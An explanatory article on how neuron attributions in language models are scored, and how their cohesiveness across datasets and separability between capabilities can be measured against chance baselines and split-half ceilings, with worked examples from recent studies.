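# Testing neuron attributions in language models by consistency across datasets and separation between capabilities

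## What a neuron attribution claims, and why it is hard to check

Neuron attribution is a family of interpretability methods for finding the parts of a neural network that contribute to a given behaviour. A researcher runs a language model on inputs that call for some capability, such as addition or factual recall, and the method scores every neuron by its contribution. The highest-scoring neurons form the located set, which papers often present as the part of the model that carries the capability. There is no known correct set to compare it with, so researchers use two indirect tests instead of measuring accuracy: cohesiveness, which is how far the located sets for one capability agree across datasets, wordings or languages, and separability, which is how far the sets for different capabilities differ.

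Suppose a team claims that 300 neurons in a language model do arithmetic. What would have to be true of the model for the claim to be correct?

Published claims do have this form. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) summarizes earlier work as finding that a small subset of neurons, mostly in the middle and later layers, plays a causal role in arithmetic, and that removing it ruins arithmetic while leaving many other abilities comparatively intact. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, one source of that finding, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) ran Meta's Llama 3 8B on short prompts such as "226 − 68 =" and concluded that about 200 neurons in each middle and late layer, roughly 1.5 per cent of the layer, are enough for correct answers.

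### The feed-forward block and its neurons

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of numbers for each one. In every layer, an attention step first adds information from other tokens to that vector. A feed-forward block, also called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), then processes each token's vector separately and adds its output. *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2023) writes a layer's output as the sum of its input, the attention output and the feed-forward output.

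The feed-forward block first expands the vector x into a much longer list of numbers, the hidden layer, and then projects that list back down to the original length. A neuron is one entry in the long list, and the number it takes on a given input is its activation. In the gated blocks of recent models, which Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, describe, the activation of neuron i is a product of two terms:

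aᵢ = σ(gᵢ · x) × (uᵢ · x)

Here gᵢ and uᵢ are weight vectors fixed by training, and σ is a nonlinear function that lets one term act as a gate on the other. The projection back down then amounts to a weighted sum:

block output = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ

Each neuron has its own output vector vᵢ, and its activation determines how much of that vector enters the sum. For example, Nikankin and colleagues report that neuron 12439 in layer 24 of Llama 3 8B activates strongly on subtraction prompts whose result lies between 150 and 180, and that its output vector raises the scores of number tokens in the same range. Many such small contributions add up to the model's answer.

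Some authors use "neuron" more broadly. In their survey *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021) use it for any single output dimension of any component, including attention heads. Claims that locate a capability in particular neurons mostly concern the hidden units of feed-forward blocks.

### Four ways of scoring a neuron

The simplest score is a difference between two averages:

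score(i) = mean of aᵢ on arithmetic inputs − mean of aᵢ on other inputs

The intuition is that a neuron more active during arithmetic probably has something to do with arithmetic. Some studies skip the subtraction and rank neurons by mean activation alone, which favours neurons that are highly active on everything. Sajjad and colleagues class such scores as corpus-based methods. They point out that these methods consider each neuron separately, so they can miss groups that encode something only jointly, and that they do not connect the neuron to the model's output.

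Integrated gradients make that connection. *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021) applied the technique to feed-forward neurons. Let P(z) be the probability of the correct answer when the researcher holds neuron i at the value z, and let āᵢ be the value it actually takes. Then

score(i) = āᵢ × ∫₀¹ P′(α āᵢ) dα

P′ is the gradient, the rate at which P changes as the neuron's value changes. The expression adds up the changes in P as the neuron goes from zero to its real value, āᵢ. If only this neuron changes, the expression equals P(āᵢ) − P(0), the amount by which P would fall if the neuron were set to zero. In practice, researchers replace the integral with a sum over a few steps, which introduces some error.

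The choice of P also matters because a neuron can raise the probability of both right and wrong answers, as *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2026) notes. The paper uses multiple-choice questions and defines P as the probability of the correct option relative to the other three.

Attribution patching replaces the zero with a second input. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, build pairs of problems that differ in one detail and have different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. With x for the original problem, x′ for the altered one, and m for the logit difference (the gap between the model's raw scores for the two answers),

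score(i) = (aᵢ(x) − aᵢ(x′)) × ∂m/∂aᵢ

up to a sign convention. The score is large when the neuron's activation differs a lot between the two problems and the answer is sensitive to that difference. The attraction is cost. Actually swapping the activations one neuron at a time would take a separate run for each of several hundred thousand neurons, whereas one gradient computation covers them all.

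The estimates treat a curved response as a straight line. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026), which compares them with the results of real swaps for attention heads and, in some models, neurons, predicts the largest errors where the curvature of the response dominates. According to its theory, on the same task of picking the right name to complete a sentence, the estimates should be accurate for the small model GPT-2 but inaccurate for Pythia-410M.

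The two gradient scores also measure different things. A neuron with the same activation on 86 + 15 and 86 + 16 gets a patching score of zero even if the model depends on it heavily, but integrated gradients from a zero baseline may rank it first.

Sparse probes come at the problem from the side of information. The researcher trains a simple linear classifier to read some property off the activations, for example whether the prompt is an addition problem, by choosing weights wᵢ that minimise

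classification error + λ₁ Σ|wᵢ| + λ₂ Σwᵢ²

and then ranks neurons by the size of their weights. A neuron with a large weight is one the classifier relies on. The penalty terms shape the answer in advance. As Sajjad and colleagues explain, the first penalty (L1) drives most weights to zero and so yields a few specialised neurons, the second (L2) spreads weight over correlated groups, and the combination of the two, called elastic net, is a compromise. They also warn that a probe may simply memorise its task, in which case its weights reflect the classifier more than the model.

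### From scores to a located set

Each of these methods gives every neuron a score. Someone then has to choose a cutoff to turn those scores into a set of, say, 300 neurons.

A top-k cut keeps a fixed number of neurons. Han and colleagues take the top 0.1 per cent for each task, and repeat their analysis with cuts from 0.05 to 5 per cent. A threshold keeps every neuron whose score exceeds some value. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, used one to study how a model answers a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They kept the 257 neurons that each accounted for at least 0.5 per cent of the output they wanted to explain, then picked out by hand 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. A top-k cut returns k neurons even when the model cannot do the task and the scores are noise, while a threshold returns sets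 of different sizes for different inputs, which makes them harder to compare.

Researchers also differ in how they treat neurons that push against the correct answer, which get negative scores. Li and colleagues keep the top K neurons as "good" and the bottom K as "bad". Others rank by absolute value, which mixes the two. *Pre-carved Niches* (2026), a study of how task-specific neurons form early in training, used both a signed and an absolute-value cut. Only 28 per cent of the neurons selected by either cut were selected by both, and the underlying scores correlated at 0.30. Two teams could therefore analyse the same model with the same family of methods and publish mostly different neurons, without either making a mistake.

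### What "these neurons do arithmetic" may mean

Back to the 300 neurons. The claim has at least four readings, and they are not equally hard to establish.

In its weakest form, the claim is only that the neurons are active while the model does sums. This is easy to show but establishes little, because it is also true of any neuron that responds to digits, and such a neuron would be just as active on a page of phone numbers.

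A somewhat stronger reading is that the neurons' activations predict whether the model will answer correctly. A probe can test this if its labels are right and wrong answers. But problems with small numbers are presumably easier, so a neuron that responds to small numbers would predict success even if the model didn't use it to work out the sum. Lucky answers are also a problem, because a model that leans towards option B will get some multiple-choice questions right by chance, and the neurons behind that leaning will look helpful on those questions. Li and colleagues guard against this by asking each question three times with the options in a different order and adding up the scores.

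On the causal reading, the model relies on the neurons for arithmetic, so removing them would make it worse at arithmetic. Integrated gradients and attribution patching estimate this kind of effect. Han and colleagues note that their own scores are linear approximations of a neuron's causal role and do not test it directly. The direct test is ablation, in which the researcher sets a neuron's activation to zero, to its average or to its value on another input and observes how the model's behavior changes.

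Neurons can also be sufficient for a task without being necessary. Nikankin and colleagues kept the 200 most important neurons in each middle and late layer, set the remaining neurons there to their average values, and found that the model could still complete its sums. This shows that the chosen neurons are enough, given everything else that was left in place, but not that the model would fail without them, since other neurons might be able to do the same work. The parts left in place also include attention heads, which, according to *Interpreting Arithmetic Mechanism in Large Language Models through Comparative Neuron Analysis* (2024), activate the deep feed-forward neurons.

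The strongest reading is that these neurons are necessary for arithmetic and for nothing else. Readers often take a phrase like "arithmetic neurons" this way, but a score from arithmetic inputs alone can't support that reading, because such a score doesn't show whether other capabilities also depend on these neurons.

What a neuron attribution claims also depends on how finely one divides capabilities. Nikankin and colleagues found that roughly 45 per cent of the important neurons for each operator were unique to that operator, enough for them to treat addition, subtraction, multiplication and division as four separate circuits. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) divides arithmetic by digit position instead, with distinct groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds digits of the result. A neuron that promotes answers between 150 and 180 is involved in arithmetic, but calling it an arithmetic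 neuron greatly overstates what it does.

### No answer key

A neuron attribution in an ordinary trained model is hard to check because there is no known correct answer to compare it with. Engineers choose the architecture and the training data, and an optimisation procedure then adjusts billions of weights to improve the model's predictions. Nobody assigns a role to neuron 12439, so there is no record of what it is supposed to do. Researchers can build special networks where the answer is known, as in *Sparse Transformer* (2026), whose feed-forward blocks add up a small number of vectors that are known by construction. However, a method's success on such networks does not establish that it works in an ordinary model.

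Attributions may also be hard to check because a unique right answer may not exist. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, worked with riddles such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" For each riddle he chose 12 neurons and overwrote their activations with those from the simpler question of who the main character is. In most cases the model's preferred answer flipped, in this example from Scar to Simba. He then tried all 4,096 subsets of the 12. Among the riddles where the full group flipped the answer, two subsets with no neuron in common could each flip it alone in 3 of 10 cases for one small model, 7 of 10 for another and 7 of 8 for a third. In such cases, two attributions could name entirely different neurons and both be right. These results are pilot-scale, with at most 11 riddles per model.

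Psychologists have long had to measure things without known correct values to check against, and they distinguish between reliability and validity. A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it measures what it is meant to measure. An arithmetic exam written in difficult English may be highly reliable, ranking the same pupils in the same order every year, but not very valid, because it mostly ranks them by their English.

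Another of Yavuz's experiments is the neuron version of that exam. He gave Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, ten two-option questions about capital cities and selected 12 neurons by the effect of setting them to zero. The result looked excellent by the usual standards. Zeroing the group cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27 per cent, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The same neuron, number 692 in layer 14, ranked strongest for all ten questions and for ten new ones.

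Then he replaced the 12 activations with the values the same neurons take on other capital questions, and the answers barely changed. The activations were nearly constant across questions, typically deviating from their average by 0.12 against a typical size of 2.53. The model depends on this steady signal, but Yavuz found no evidence that it carries information about Paris or Stockholm. Someone who judged the attribution by whether it came out the same each time would have rated it almost perfect.

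The basic difficulty with cohesiveness is that a shared prompt format or an always-on neuron can produce agreement across datasets as well as a correct attribution can. Agreement is therefore primarily evidence of reliability. Separability is closer to a test of validity, because a signal common to every task should make the neuron sets for different capabilities overlap. But the sets can also differ because the datasets use different words, or because noisy scores put different neurons above the selection threshold each time.

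### Whether neurons are the right units

Neuron attribution assumes that capabilities can sensibly be attributed to neurons, which many researchers doubt. The main objection is that neurons are often polysemantic, meaning that a single neuron responds to several unrelated things. If one neuron is active on both sums and legal citations, no set of whole neurons can capture arithmetic and leave out law. *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features via Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Shafran, Geiger and Geva, 2025) describes how such evidence moved the field from neurons towards directions in activation space, which are weighted combinations of many neurons. A popular tool for finding these directions is the sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary.

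Arora and colleagues argue that the field moved too quickly. Their main test was subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, where the model must continue "The parents" with "are" and "The parent" with "is". They ranked units by attribution on 300 pairs of sentences, kept the top k, set all the others to their average activation, and measured on 40 new pairs how much of the model's behaviour survived:

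faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m is the logit difference between the right and the wrong verb form, M is the intact model, C is the model with only the kept units working normally, and ∅ is the model with every unit set to its average. A value of 1 means that the kept units reproduce the full behaviour. A reverse test ablated the kept units and left the rest alone, and its ideal result is 0.

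Earlier comparisons had treated the coordinates of the block's output as "neurons". Arora and colleagues used the units of the hidden layer instead, which made the sets they needed about 100 times smaller. They hypothesize that individual hidden units have a special status that the output coordinates lack, because the nonlinearity acts on each hidden unit separately. They also replaced integrated gradients with RelP, which multiplies the activation difference by a gradient from a version of the model whose nonlinear steps they hold fixed. With both changes, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect results on both tests, a set as sparse as sparse autoencoder features could provide. In a second experiment, on 50 questions about state capitals, rescaling a single neuron's activation switched the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most cases.

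This is good evidence that small sets of neurons can control a behaviour, but weaker evidence about what those neurons do in general. Agreement in templated sentences is a narrow task, and a small set can control a behaviour even if every neuron in it does other things in other contexts.

Shabalin and Piotrowski give some support to both views. They compared neurons with the features of transcoders, which are learned substitutes for feed-forward blocks, designed to be easier to interpret. In late layers, more than half of all feature activations came from features that closely matched a single neuron. But transcoders also had features for specific two-word phrases that no single neuron detected.

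Their most useful result for attribution is that neurons were about as consistent in meaning as transcoder features at their highest activations, but clearly less consistent over their whole range of activation. An average over all inputs, like the mean-activation score, mixes the highest activations with weaker ones, and a located set then includes or excludes the neuron as a whole.

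## How the two scores are computed, and what chance alone would give

An attribution method with a cutoff turns each dataset into a list of neuron numbers, and comparing two lists is a matter of counting. Suppose a team locates neurons for arithmetic on three datasets and neurons for factual recall on three others. The six located sets form 15 pairs: three within arithmetic, three within recall, and nine that combine an arithmetic set with a recall set. The cohesiveness of arithmetic is the average overlap of its three pairs. Arithmetic and recall are separable to the extent that the nine mixed pairs have a low average overlap. With J for the overlap of two sets,

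cohesiveness(c) = mean of J(Sᵢ, Sⱼ) over all pairs of datasets for capability c

separability(c, d) = 1 − mean of J(Sᵢ, Tⱼ) over all pairs of one dataset for c and one for d

Many papers leave out the subtraction and simply report the overlap between capabilities, so that a low number counts as success.

The averaging comes from research on feature selection, which is choosing which of many variables to give a predictive model. *A comparative study on feature selection for a risk prediction model* (2024) describes it as the most popular way to turn several results into one stability score. However, an average doesn't show how much the overlaps vary. Three pairs with overlaps of 0.9, 0 and 0 have the same cohesiveness as three pairs at 0.3, but the 0.9 may only reflect a prompt template that two of the datasets share.

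### Measuring the overlap of two sets

The Jaccard index divides the number of neurons in both sets by the number in either set. The overlap rate takes the share of each set that is also in the other, and averages the two shares:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

o = ½ × (|A ∩ B| / |A| + |A ∩ B| / |B|)

If both sets contain k neurons and have r in common, then J = r/(2k − r) and o = r/k, which gives a simple conversion:

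J = o / (2 − o)  and  o = 2J / (1 + J)

The Jaccard index, J, is lower than o unless the sets are identical or disjoint. Sets that share half their neurons have o = 0.50 but J = 0.33, and sets must share 82 per cent of their neurons to reach a J of 0.70.

The choice of measure matters even more when the sets differ in size, as they usually do when a threshold on the scores selects the neurons. Suppose a set of 1,000 neurons contains all of a set of 100. J is 0.10, but the overlap rate is 0.55, the average of 100 and 10 per cent. Two papers could therefore report "10 per cent overlap" and "55 per cent overlap" for the same two sets. *Stable Feature Selection for Biomarker Discovery* (2010) lists several more measures, including the Dice–Sørensen index (twice the number of shared features, divided by the sum of the two set sizes) and the Ochiai index (the geometric mean of those two percentages).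 They are 0.18 and 0.32 here. For sets of equal size, both equal the overlap rate.

Rank correlation avoids the cutoff by comparing the complete rankings. Spearman's version is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ(rᵢ − r′ᵢ)² / (n(n² − 1))

where rᵢ and r′ᵢ are the ranks of neuron i in the two lists and n is the number of neurons. It equals 1 for identical rankings and averages 0 for random ones. Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown, in *On the Use of Spearman's Rho to Measure the Stability*, prove that it is the natural measure of stability when a researcher combines several rankings by averaging the ranks.

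Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, can be badly misleading for located sets because it gives the bottom of the list as much weight as the top. Suppose a model has 352,256 neurons (32 layers of 11,008), and two rankings of them are identical except that the top 352 neurons in each occupy places 353 to 704 in the other. The located sets for the top 0.1 per cent then have no neurons in common, yet ρ is about 0.99999999. If instead the top 352 places agree exactly and all the other neurons are in random order, the located sets are identical, but ρ is about 0.003.

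### What two random sets have in common

Some overlap occurs by luck, and Kuncheva, in *A Stability Index for Feature Selection*, shows how much to expect. Hold set A fixed and paint its k neurons black and all others white. Then draw k neurons at random for set B and count the black ones. On average, the count is

expected number shared = k² / n

or, for sets of different sizes, the product of the two sizes divided by n.

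In the model with 352,256 neurons, two random sets of 352 share 0.35 neurons on average. About 70 per cent of the time they share none. Their expected Jaccard index is 0.0005.

In larger models, Han and colleagues found an average J of 0.129 for tasks within one cognitive domain and 0.030 for tasks across domains. A J of 0.129 means that the two sets share about 80 neurons, more than 200 times the chance level. A J of 0.030 would give a high separability score of 0.97, but it still means about 21 shared neurons, some 60 times the chance level. Such sets can accurately be called either "largely distinct" or "far more similar than chance".

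However, an overlap 60 times above chance is less informative than it sounds, because the baseline assumes that neurons are drawn at random from the whole model, and no attribution method does that. If both sets come from the same four layers, the pool shrinks to 44,032 neurons and the expected overlap rises from 0.35 to 2.8. If both are drawn at random from the same 5,000 neurons, perhaps those most active on any text, they share about 25 neurons and have a J of 0.036. A method that favours generally active neurons could therefore produce all 21 shared neurons in the example, even if the two capabilities had no specific mechanism in common. Similarly, a common pool of about 1,500 neurons would be enough to explain the 80 shared neurons.

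A stricter baseline would use random sets with the same number of neurons per layer as the real sets, and ideally the same average activation. This would at least control for the most obvious sources of overlap.

Chance also matters more when there are few units to choose from. *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (2021) ranked 768 units, which are coordinates of a layer's output and not feed-forward neurons, and kept the top 100. Two random sets of that size share about 13 units on average, so an overlap of 13 between two rankings would not be evidence that they agree. The paper compared three ranking methods at once, and three random sets would share about 1.7 units on average (100³/768²). The real rankings shared more than this in every case examined, so the methods agreed on at least some units.

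### How the cut changes the chance level

If each set contains a fraction p of all neurons, two random sets have an expected overlap rate of p and a Jaccard index of about p/(2 − p). In the model with 352,256 neurons, this gives:

| Neurons kept | Size of each set | Expected number shared | Overlap rate | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.1% | 352 | 0.35 | 0.001 | 0.0005 |
| Top 1% | 3,523 | 35 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
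| Top 5% | 17,613 | 881 | 0.05 | 0.026 |
| Top 40% | 140,902 | 56,361 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

Chance alone gives a Jaccard index of 0.25 when comparing the top 40 per cent of neurons, but the same index would be far above chance for the top 0.1 per cent. Raw overlap and overlap relative to chance can also move in opposite directions. When Han and colleagues widened their cut from 0.1 to 5 per cent, the overlap across domains rose from 3.0 to 10.2 per cent, but it fell from about 60 times chance to four times.

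Kuncheva's remedy is to subtract the expected overlap and rescale, so that identical sets still score 1:

corrected overlap = (r − k²/n) / (k − k²/n) = (o − p) / (1 − p)

After correction for chance, random sets score about 0 at any cut. In a simulation with random feature rankings, the average Jaccard index rose steadily as the sets grew, while the corrected index stayed near zero. According to *An information theoretic approach to quantify the stability of feature selection* (2024), these two indices appear to be the most widely accepted measures for comparing top-k lists. The correction makes almost no difference to the overlap rate at the top 0.1 per cent, but it can reverse a conclusion at the top 40 per cent.

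### SelectInfer and the top 40 per cent

*SelectInfer* (Kabakibo, Schniedermeyer and colleagues, 2026) aims to run language models on small devices by loading only the most useful feed-forward neurons into memory. The researchers score each neuron by the sum of its absolute activations over all tokens and keep the top 40 per cent of every layer. To measure consistency within a task, they gave Llama 3.2 3B ten batches of ten prompts each, selected a set of neurons from each batch, and averaged the overlap between the sets. The average overlap ranged from 58.6 per cent for PIQA, a question-answering dataset, to 69.5 per cent for CNN/DailyMail, a collection of news articles to summarise. They report an overlap of only 24 to 26 per cent between tasks and take this as proof that each task activates its own set of neurons.

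Kabakibo and colleagues do not define "overlap", so one has to try the candidates. They also report a different figure for the overlap between tasks, 68 to 72 per cent, as evidence that a stable core of neurons is active whatever the task. That figure comes from the same model with the same cut. Here are all three results after Kuncheva's correction, first on the assumption that they are overlap rates and then on the assumption that they are Jaccard indices:

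| Reported overlap | Corrected, if an overlap rate | Corrected, if a Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|
| Within a task: 58.6–69.5% | 0.31 to 0.49 | 0.56 to 0.70 |
| Between tasks, for the stable core: 68–72% | 0.47 to 0.53 | 0.68 to 0.73 |
| Between tasks, for specialisation: 24–26% | −0.27 to −0.23 | −0.02 to 0.02 |

The agreement within a task is clearly above chance whether the figures are Jaccard indices or overlap rates. If the 24 to 26 per cent between tasks is a Jaccard index, the sets for two tasks have no more in common than random sets do. If it is an overlap rate, they have far less in common. In a layer of 10,000 neurons, the overlap rate of two random sets would rarely be more than one or two percentage points away from 40 per cent, so an overlap of 25 per cent would mean that the sets for question answering and translation systematically share fewer neurons than random sets do.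 Neither result is plausible for a score that favours neurons with high activation on everything.

A switch between the two measures cannot explain how 70 per cent became 25 either. An overlap rate of 70 per cent is a Jaccard index of 54 per cent, and a Jaccard index of 70 per cent is an overlap rate of 82 per cent. The lower figures may be shares of the whole layer. If two sets each contain 40 per cent of the layer and have 24 to 26 per cent of it in common, they share 60 to 65 per cent of their neurons, which is not far from the higher figures. In that case the low figure would be no evidence of specialisation. Alternatively, Kabakibo and colleagues may have removed the common core before they made the second comparison, and the right chance level would then depend on how many neurons were left.

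The ranking is still useful in practice. When Kabakibo and colleagues loaded 70 per cent of the neurons at random instead of by score, the exact-match score of Llama 3.2 3B on the question-answering dataset SQuADv2 fell from 11.60 to 0.26. The score of Qwen2.5-3B fell much less, from 35.69 to 29.65. But the loaded neurons included both task-specific and general ones, so this comparison cannot show that different tasks have different neurons.

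### Testing whether an overlap is more than luck

The hypergeometric test asks how often random sets would overlap at least as much as the real ones. Kuncheva's painted neurons give the probability of exactly r shared neurons:

P(r) = C(k, r) × C(n − k, k − r) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The p-value is the sum of P(r) over the observed r and every larger value. In the example with 352 neurons per set, random sets share at least one neuron about 30 per cent of the time and at least three about 0.6 per cent of the time. Three shared neurons out of 352 would therefore be enough for statistical significance at the usual 5 per cent level.

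In a more extreme case, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, searched for neurons that predict whether the model Gemma 3 4B is hallucinating, which here means answering a question wrongly. Using a sparse probe with an L1 penalty, they selected only ten of the model's 348,160 feed-forward neurons on TriviaQA (trivia questions), eight on BioASQ (biomedical questions) and four on NQ-Open (web questions). The TriviaQA and NQ-Open sets shared one neuron. The overlap expected by chance is about 0.0001 neurons, so one shared neuron gives a p-value of about 1 in 10,000, and they list it as a significant overlap.

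The overlap is significant, but three of the four neurons selected on NQ-Open were not selected on TriviaQA. The p-value measures how surprising the overlap would be if both sets were random, not how large it is. The test also allowed the random sets to come from anywhere in the model. In their switching-off experiments, Cavus and colleagues compared the selected neurons with random ones from the same layers, and a similar restriction would have made the overlap test stricter.

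A permutation test suits the comparison between cohesiveness and separability better. Its question is whether sets with the same capability label overlap more than sets with different labels. The researcher calculates

D = mean overlap within capabilities − mean overlap between capabilities

then shuffles the labels among the datasets, recalculates D, and repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which D is at least as large as it was with the real labels. The test needs no theory of what random neurons look like, because the located sets themselves never change. If every set contains the same 200 busy neurons, those neurons raise the overlap within and between capabilities alike, and the shuffled values rise along with the real one.

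It does need enough datasets. There are only ten ways to divide six datasets into two groups of three, so a team with three datasets for arithmetic and three for recall can't get a p-value below 0.1, however clean its result. With four of each there are 35 ways, and the lowest possible value is about 0.03. Han and colleagues had 46 tasks, which allowed them to run 10,000 random shuffles of the domain labels. It's important to shuffle whole datasets here. Their 46 tasks form 1,035 pairs, but every task appears in 45 of them, and a test that treated the pairs as independent would greatly exaggerate the evidence. (A team that instead tests each pair separately has to control the number of false discoveries, since about 50 of 1,035 pairs would pass a 5 per cent test by luck.)

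A tiny p-value shows that the labels predict which sets overlap, but that result can come from a difference in wording between the datasets as well as from a difference in capability.

### Split-half agreement as a ceiling

The overlap expected between random sets of neurons is the baseline for an overlap score. The highest achievable score is usually below 1, because an attribution from a limited number of prompts is noisy and would differ somewhat even on new prompts of the same kind.

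Split-half agreement measures how consistently the method locates the same neurons within one dataset. A researcher divides the dataset into two random halves, runs the attribution on each, calculates the overlap between the two sets of neurons, and averages the result over many random divisions. Suppose two arithmetic datasets have an overlap (J) of 0.40 with each other. If each has a split-half agreement of 0.42, they agree about as well as the method allows. If each has a split-half agreement of 0.95, the method is precise enough to show that the datasets mostly lead to different neurons.

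Each set must be based on the same amount of data in both comparisons. When Kuncheva selected features to distinguish spam from other e-mail, the selection became more stable when she estimated the quality of each candidate set from 100 random divisions of the data instead of ten. *SelectInfer* measures agreement within a task from batches of ten prompts, but its figure of 68 to 72 per cent between tasks comes from 100 prompts per task. Sets for different tasks therefore appear to agree at least as well as sets for the same task, perhaps entirely because of the larger samples. The simplest solution is to calculate the overlap between datasets from halves as well, so that every set is based on a similar number of prompts.

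Cavus and colleagues used the bootstrap, which is related to the split-half method. They drew five new samples from each dataset with replacement, so that some questions appeared several times and others not at all, and refitted the probe on each. The average Jaccard index between the resulting sets was 0.69 for BioASQ, 0.47 for TriviaQA and 0.45 for NQ-Open. These ceilings are probably somewhat too high, because two such samples share about 40 per cent of the dataset's questions, whereas two halves share none.

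Between datasets, the Jaccard index was 0.286 for TriviaQA and BioASQ, 0.077 for TriviaQA and NQ-Open, and zero for BioASQ and NQ-Open. A repeat on TriviaQA itself reached only 0.47, so much of the apparent disagreement between trivia and biomedical questions could be noise in the probe. Noise is a less convincing explanation for the NQ-Open values, which are far below 0.45, though the sets are tiny. A set of four neurons and a set of ten cannot have an index above 0.40, even if the larger contains the smaller.

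Part of the noise comes from correlated neurons. Of the 22 neurons that the probe selected on the three datasets, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one unselected neuron. An L1 penalty tends to keep one member of a correlated group more or less arbitrarily, so a slightly different sample can change which one it keeps. The selected sets then contain different neurons but carry much the same information. The Jaccard index counts a near-duplicate as a complete miss. *Stable Feature Selection for Biomarker Discovery* includes a measure that takes account of highly correlated features in the two sets.

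For separability, the ceiling matters even more than the floor. Two random sets of 352 neurons have a separability of 0.9995, so a method that returned noise would pass a test that required only low overlap. A researcher needs to show that sets for different capabilities overlap clearly less than two sets for the same capability. For example, a separability of 0.97 is impressive if split-half agreement is 0.80, but worthless if it is 0.03.

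### Other names, and other meanings of "separability"

The terms are not standardised. Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2018), in *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms*, use "stability" for how robust a selection is to changes in the data, and they note that the field has many competing measures of it and has not agreed on one. Kuncheva calls her index for two sets "consistency" and its average over many sets "stability". Low overlap between capabilities is also called "specificity" or "selectivity". For example, *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (2025) uses "specificity" for neurons that few languages share. It also labels its overlap charts "jaccard distance", which normally means 1 − J and so falls as overlap rises.

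"Separability" has at least two other meanings. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a property of a single neuron, meaning one coordinate of a layer's hidden state or one feature of a sparse autoencoder. The paper first measures overlap. For each concept in a dataset, it takes the 80 neurons with the highest mean activation, and then calculates what share of all these neurons is in every set. In Gemma 2 2B, the share was about 38 per cent for four parts of speech and nearly 9 per cent for the 14 categories of the dataset DBpedia. The two numbers are not comparable, because an intersection shrinks as the number of sets grows. A neuron that has a 90 per cent chance of being in each set has a 66 per cent chance of being in all of four, but only a 23 per cent chance of being in all of 14.

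Fereidouni and colleagues had a different objection to overlap, which is that a neuron may be highly active on two concepts and still distinguish them. If its activation is around 50 on sports articles and around 100 on business articles, it may well be in both located sets, yet anyone who saw the activation could tell which kind of article the model was reading. Their concept separability score therefore compares the distributions of activation, f₁ to fₘ, that a neuron has on m concepts:

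score = √( (H(f̄) − mean of H(fᵢ)) / log₂ m )

H is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is, and f̄ is the average of the m distributions. The score is 0 if the neuron behaves identically on every concept and 1 if the distributions do not overlap. On DBpedia, the average score over a layer's neurons was 0.405 for the ordinary model and 0.621 and 0.680 for two sparse autoencoders. The sports and business neuron would raise this score but lower separability in the sense of low overlap, so the two measures can give conflicting results for the same model.

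Chance also affects this score, because Fereidouni and colleagues assign a 1 to any neuron whose activations all belong to a single concept. In a dataset with four equally common concepts, a feature active on only three inputs would have a 1 in 16 chance of scoring 1 by luck. Sparse autoencoder features are inactive most of the time, so some of their advantage could come from this rule, unless rarely active features are too few to affect the comparison.

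Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, use the word for the gap between the scores of ranked features. They study methods that explain a prediction by scoring the model's inputs, such as the entries in a patient's medical record. Some of these methods involve random sampling and give slightly different scores on every run. Conti and colleagues ran each method 50 times per case, estimated the distribution of scores for every feature, and calculated the distance between the distributions p and q of two features with a continuous version of the Jaccard index:

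d(p, q) = 1 − ∫ min(p, q) / ∫ max(p, q)

For two bell curves of equal width, the distance is 0.55 if their centres are one standard deviation apart and 0.81 if they are two apart. A ranking is "k-stable" if the top k features are all at least some chosen distance from each other. High separability in this sense means that the features would keep the same order in another run, which is much closer to cohesiveness than to a difference between capabilities. A method with no randomness automatically gets a perfect score. On two of the four datasets that Conti and colleagues used, the popular method SHAP gave features practically the same scores on every run, so its separability reached the maximum of 1, as it would have even if those scores had been wrong.

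## What a high or a low score does and does not imply

An attribution method that ignores its input and always returns neurons 1 to 352 has a cohesiveness of 1, the highest possible value, because all its located sets are identical. A method that draws 352 neurons at random from a model with 352,256 has the opposite profile, with a separability of 0.9995 and a cohesiveness of 0.0005. Both methods are worthless, but each would look nearly perfect in a paper that reported only its higher score.

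The two tests are good to use together because they exclude both the constant method, which has a separability of 0, and the random method, which has a cohesiveness of almost 0. But a wrong attribution can still pass both tests, and a correct one can fail either.

Real methods can come close to these extremes. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, identified the most important 10 per cent of units for each of 1,000 prompts per task, then measured what share of each prompt's set recurred in at least half of the prompts. For attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks, the median share was 88.6 per cent. However, the sets for different tasks also overlapped heavily (J = 0.56), and removing another task's set reduced performance on a task about as much as removing its own. For neurons, the median share was only 3.9 per cent, and the sets for different tasks hardly overlapped.

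The neuron result isn't noise, although it resembles the random method's profile. If each prompt's set were random, practically no neuron would recur in half of 1,000 prompts. Removing a task's recurring neurons also lowered accuracy on that task by an average of 29.4 percentage points more than removing another task's recurring neurons did.

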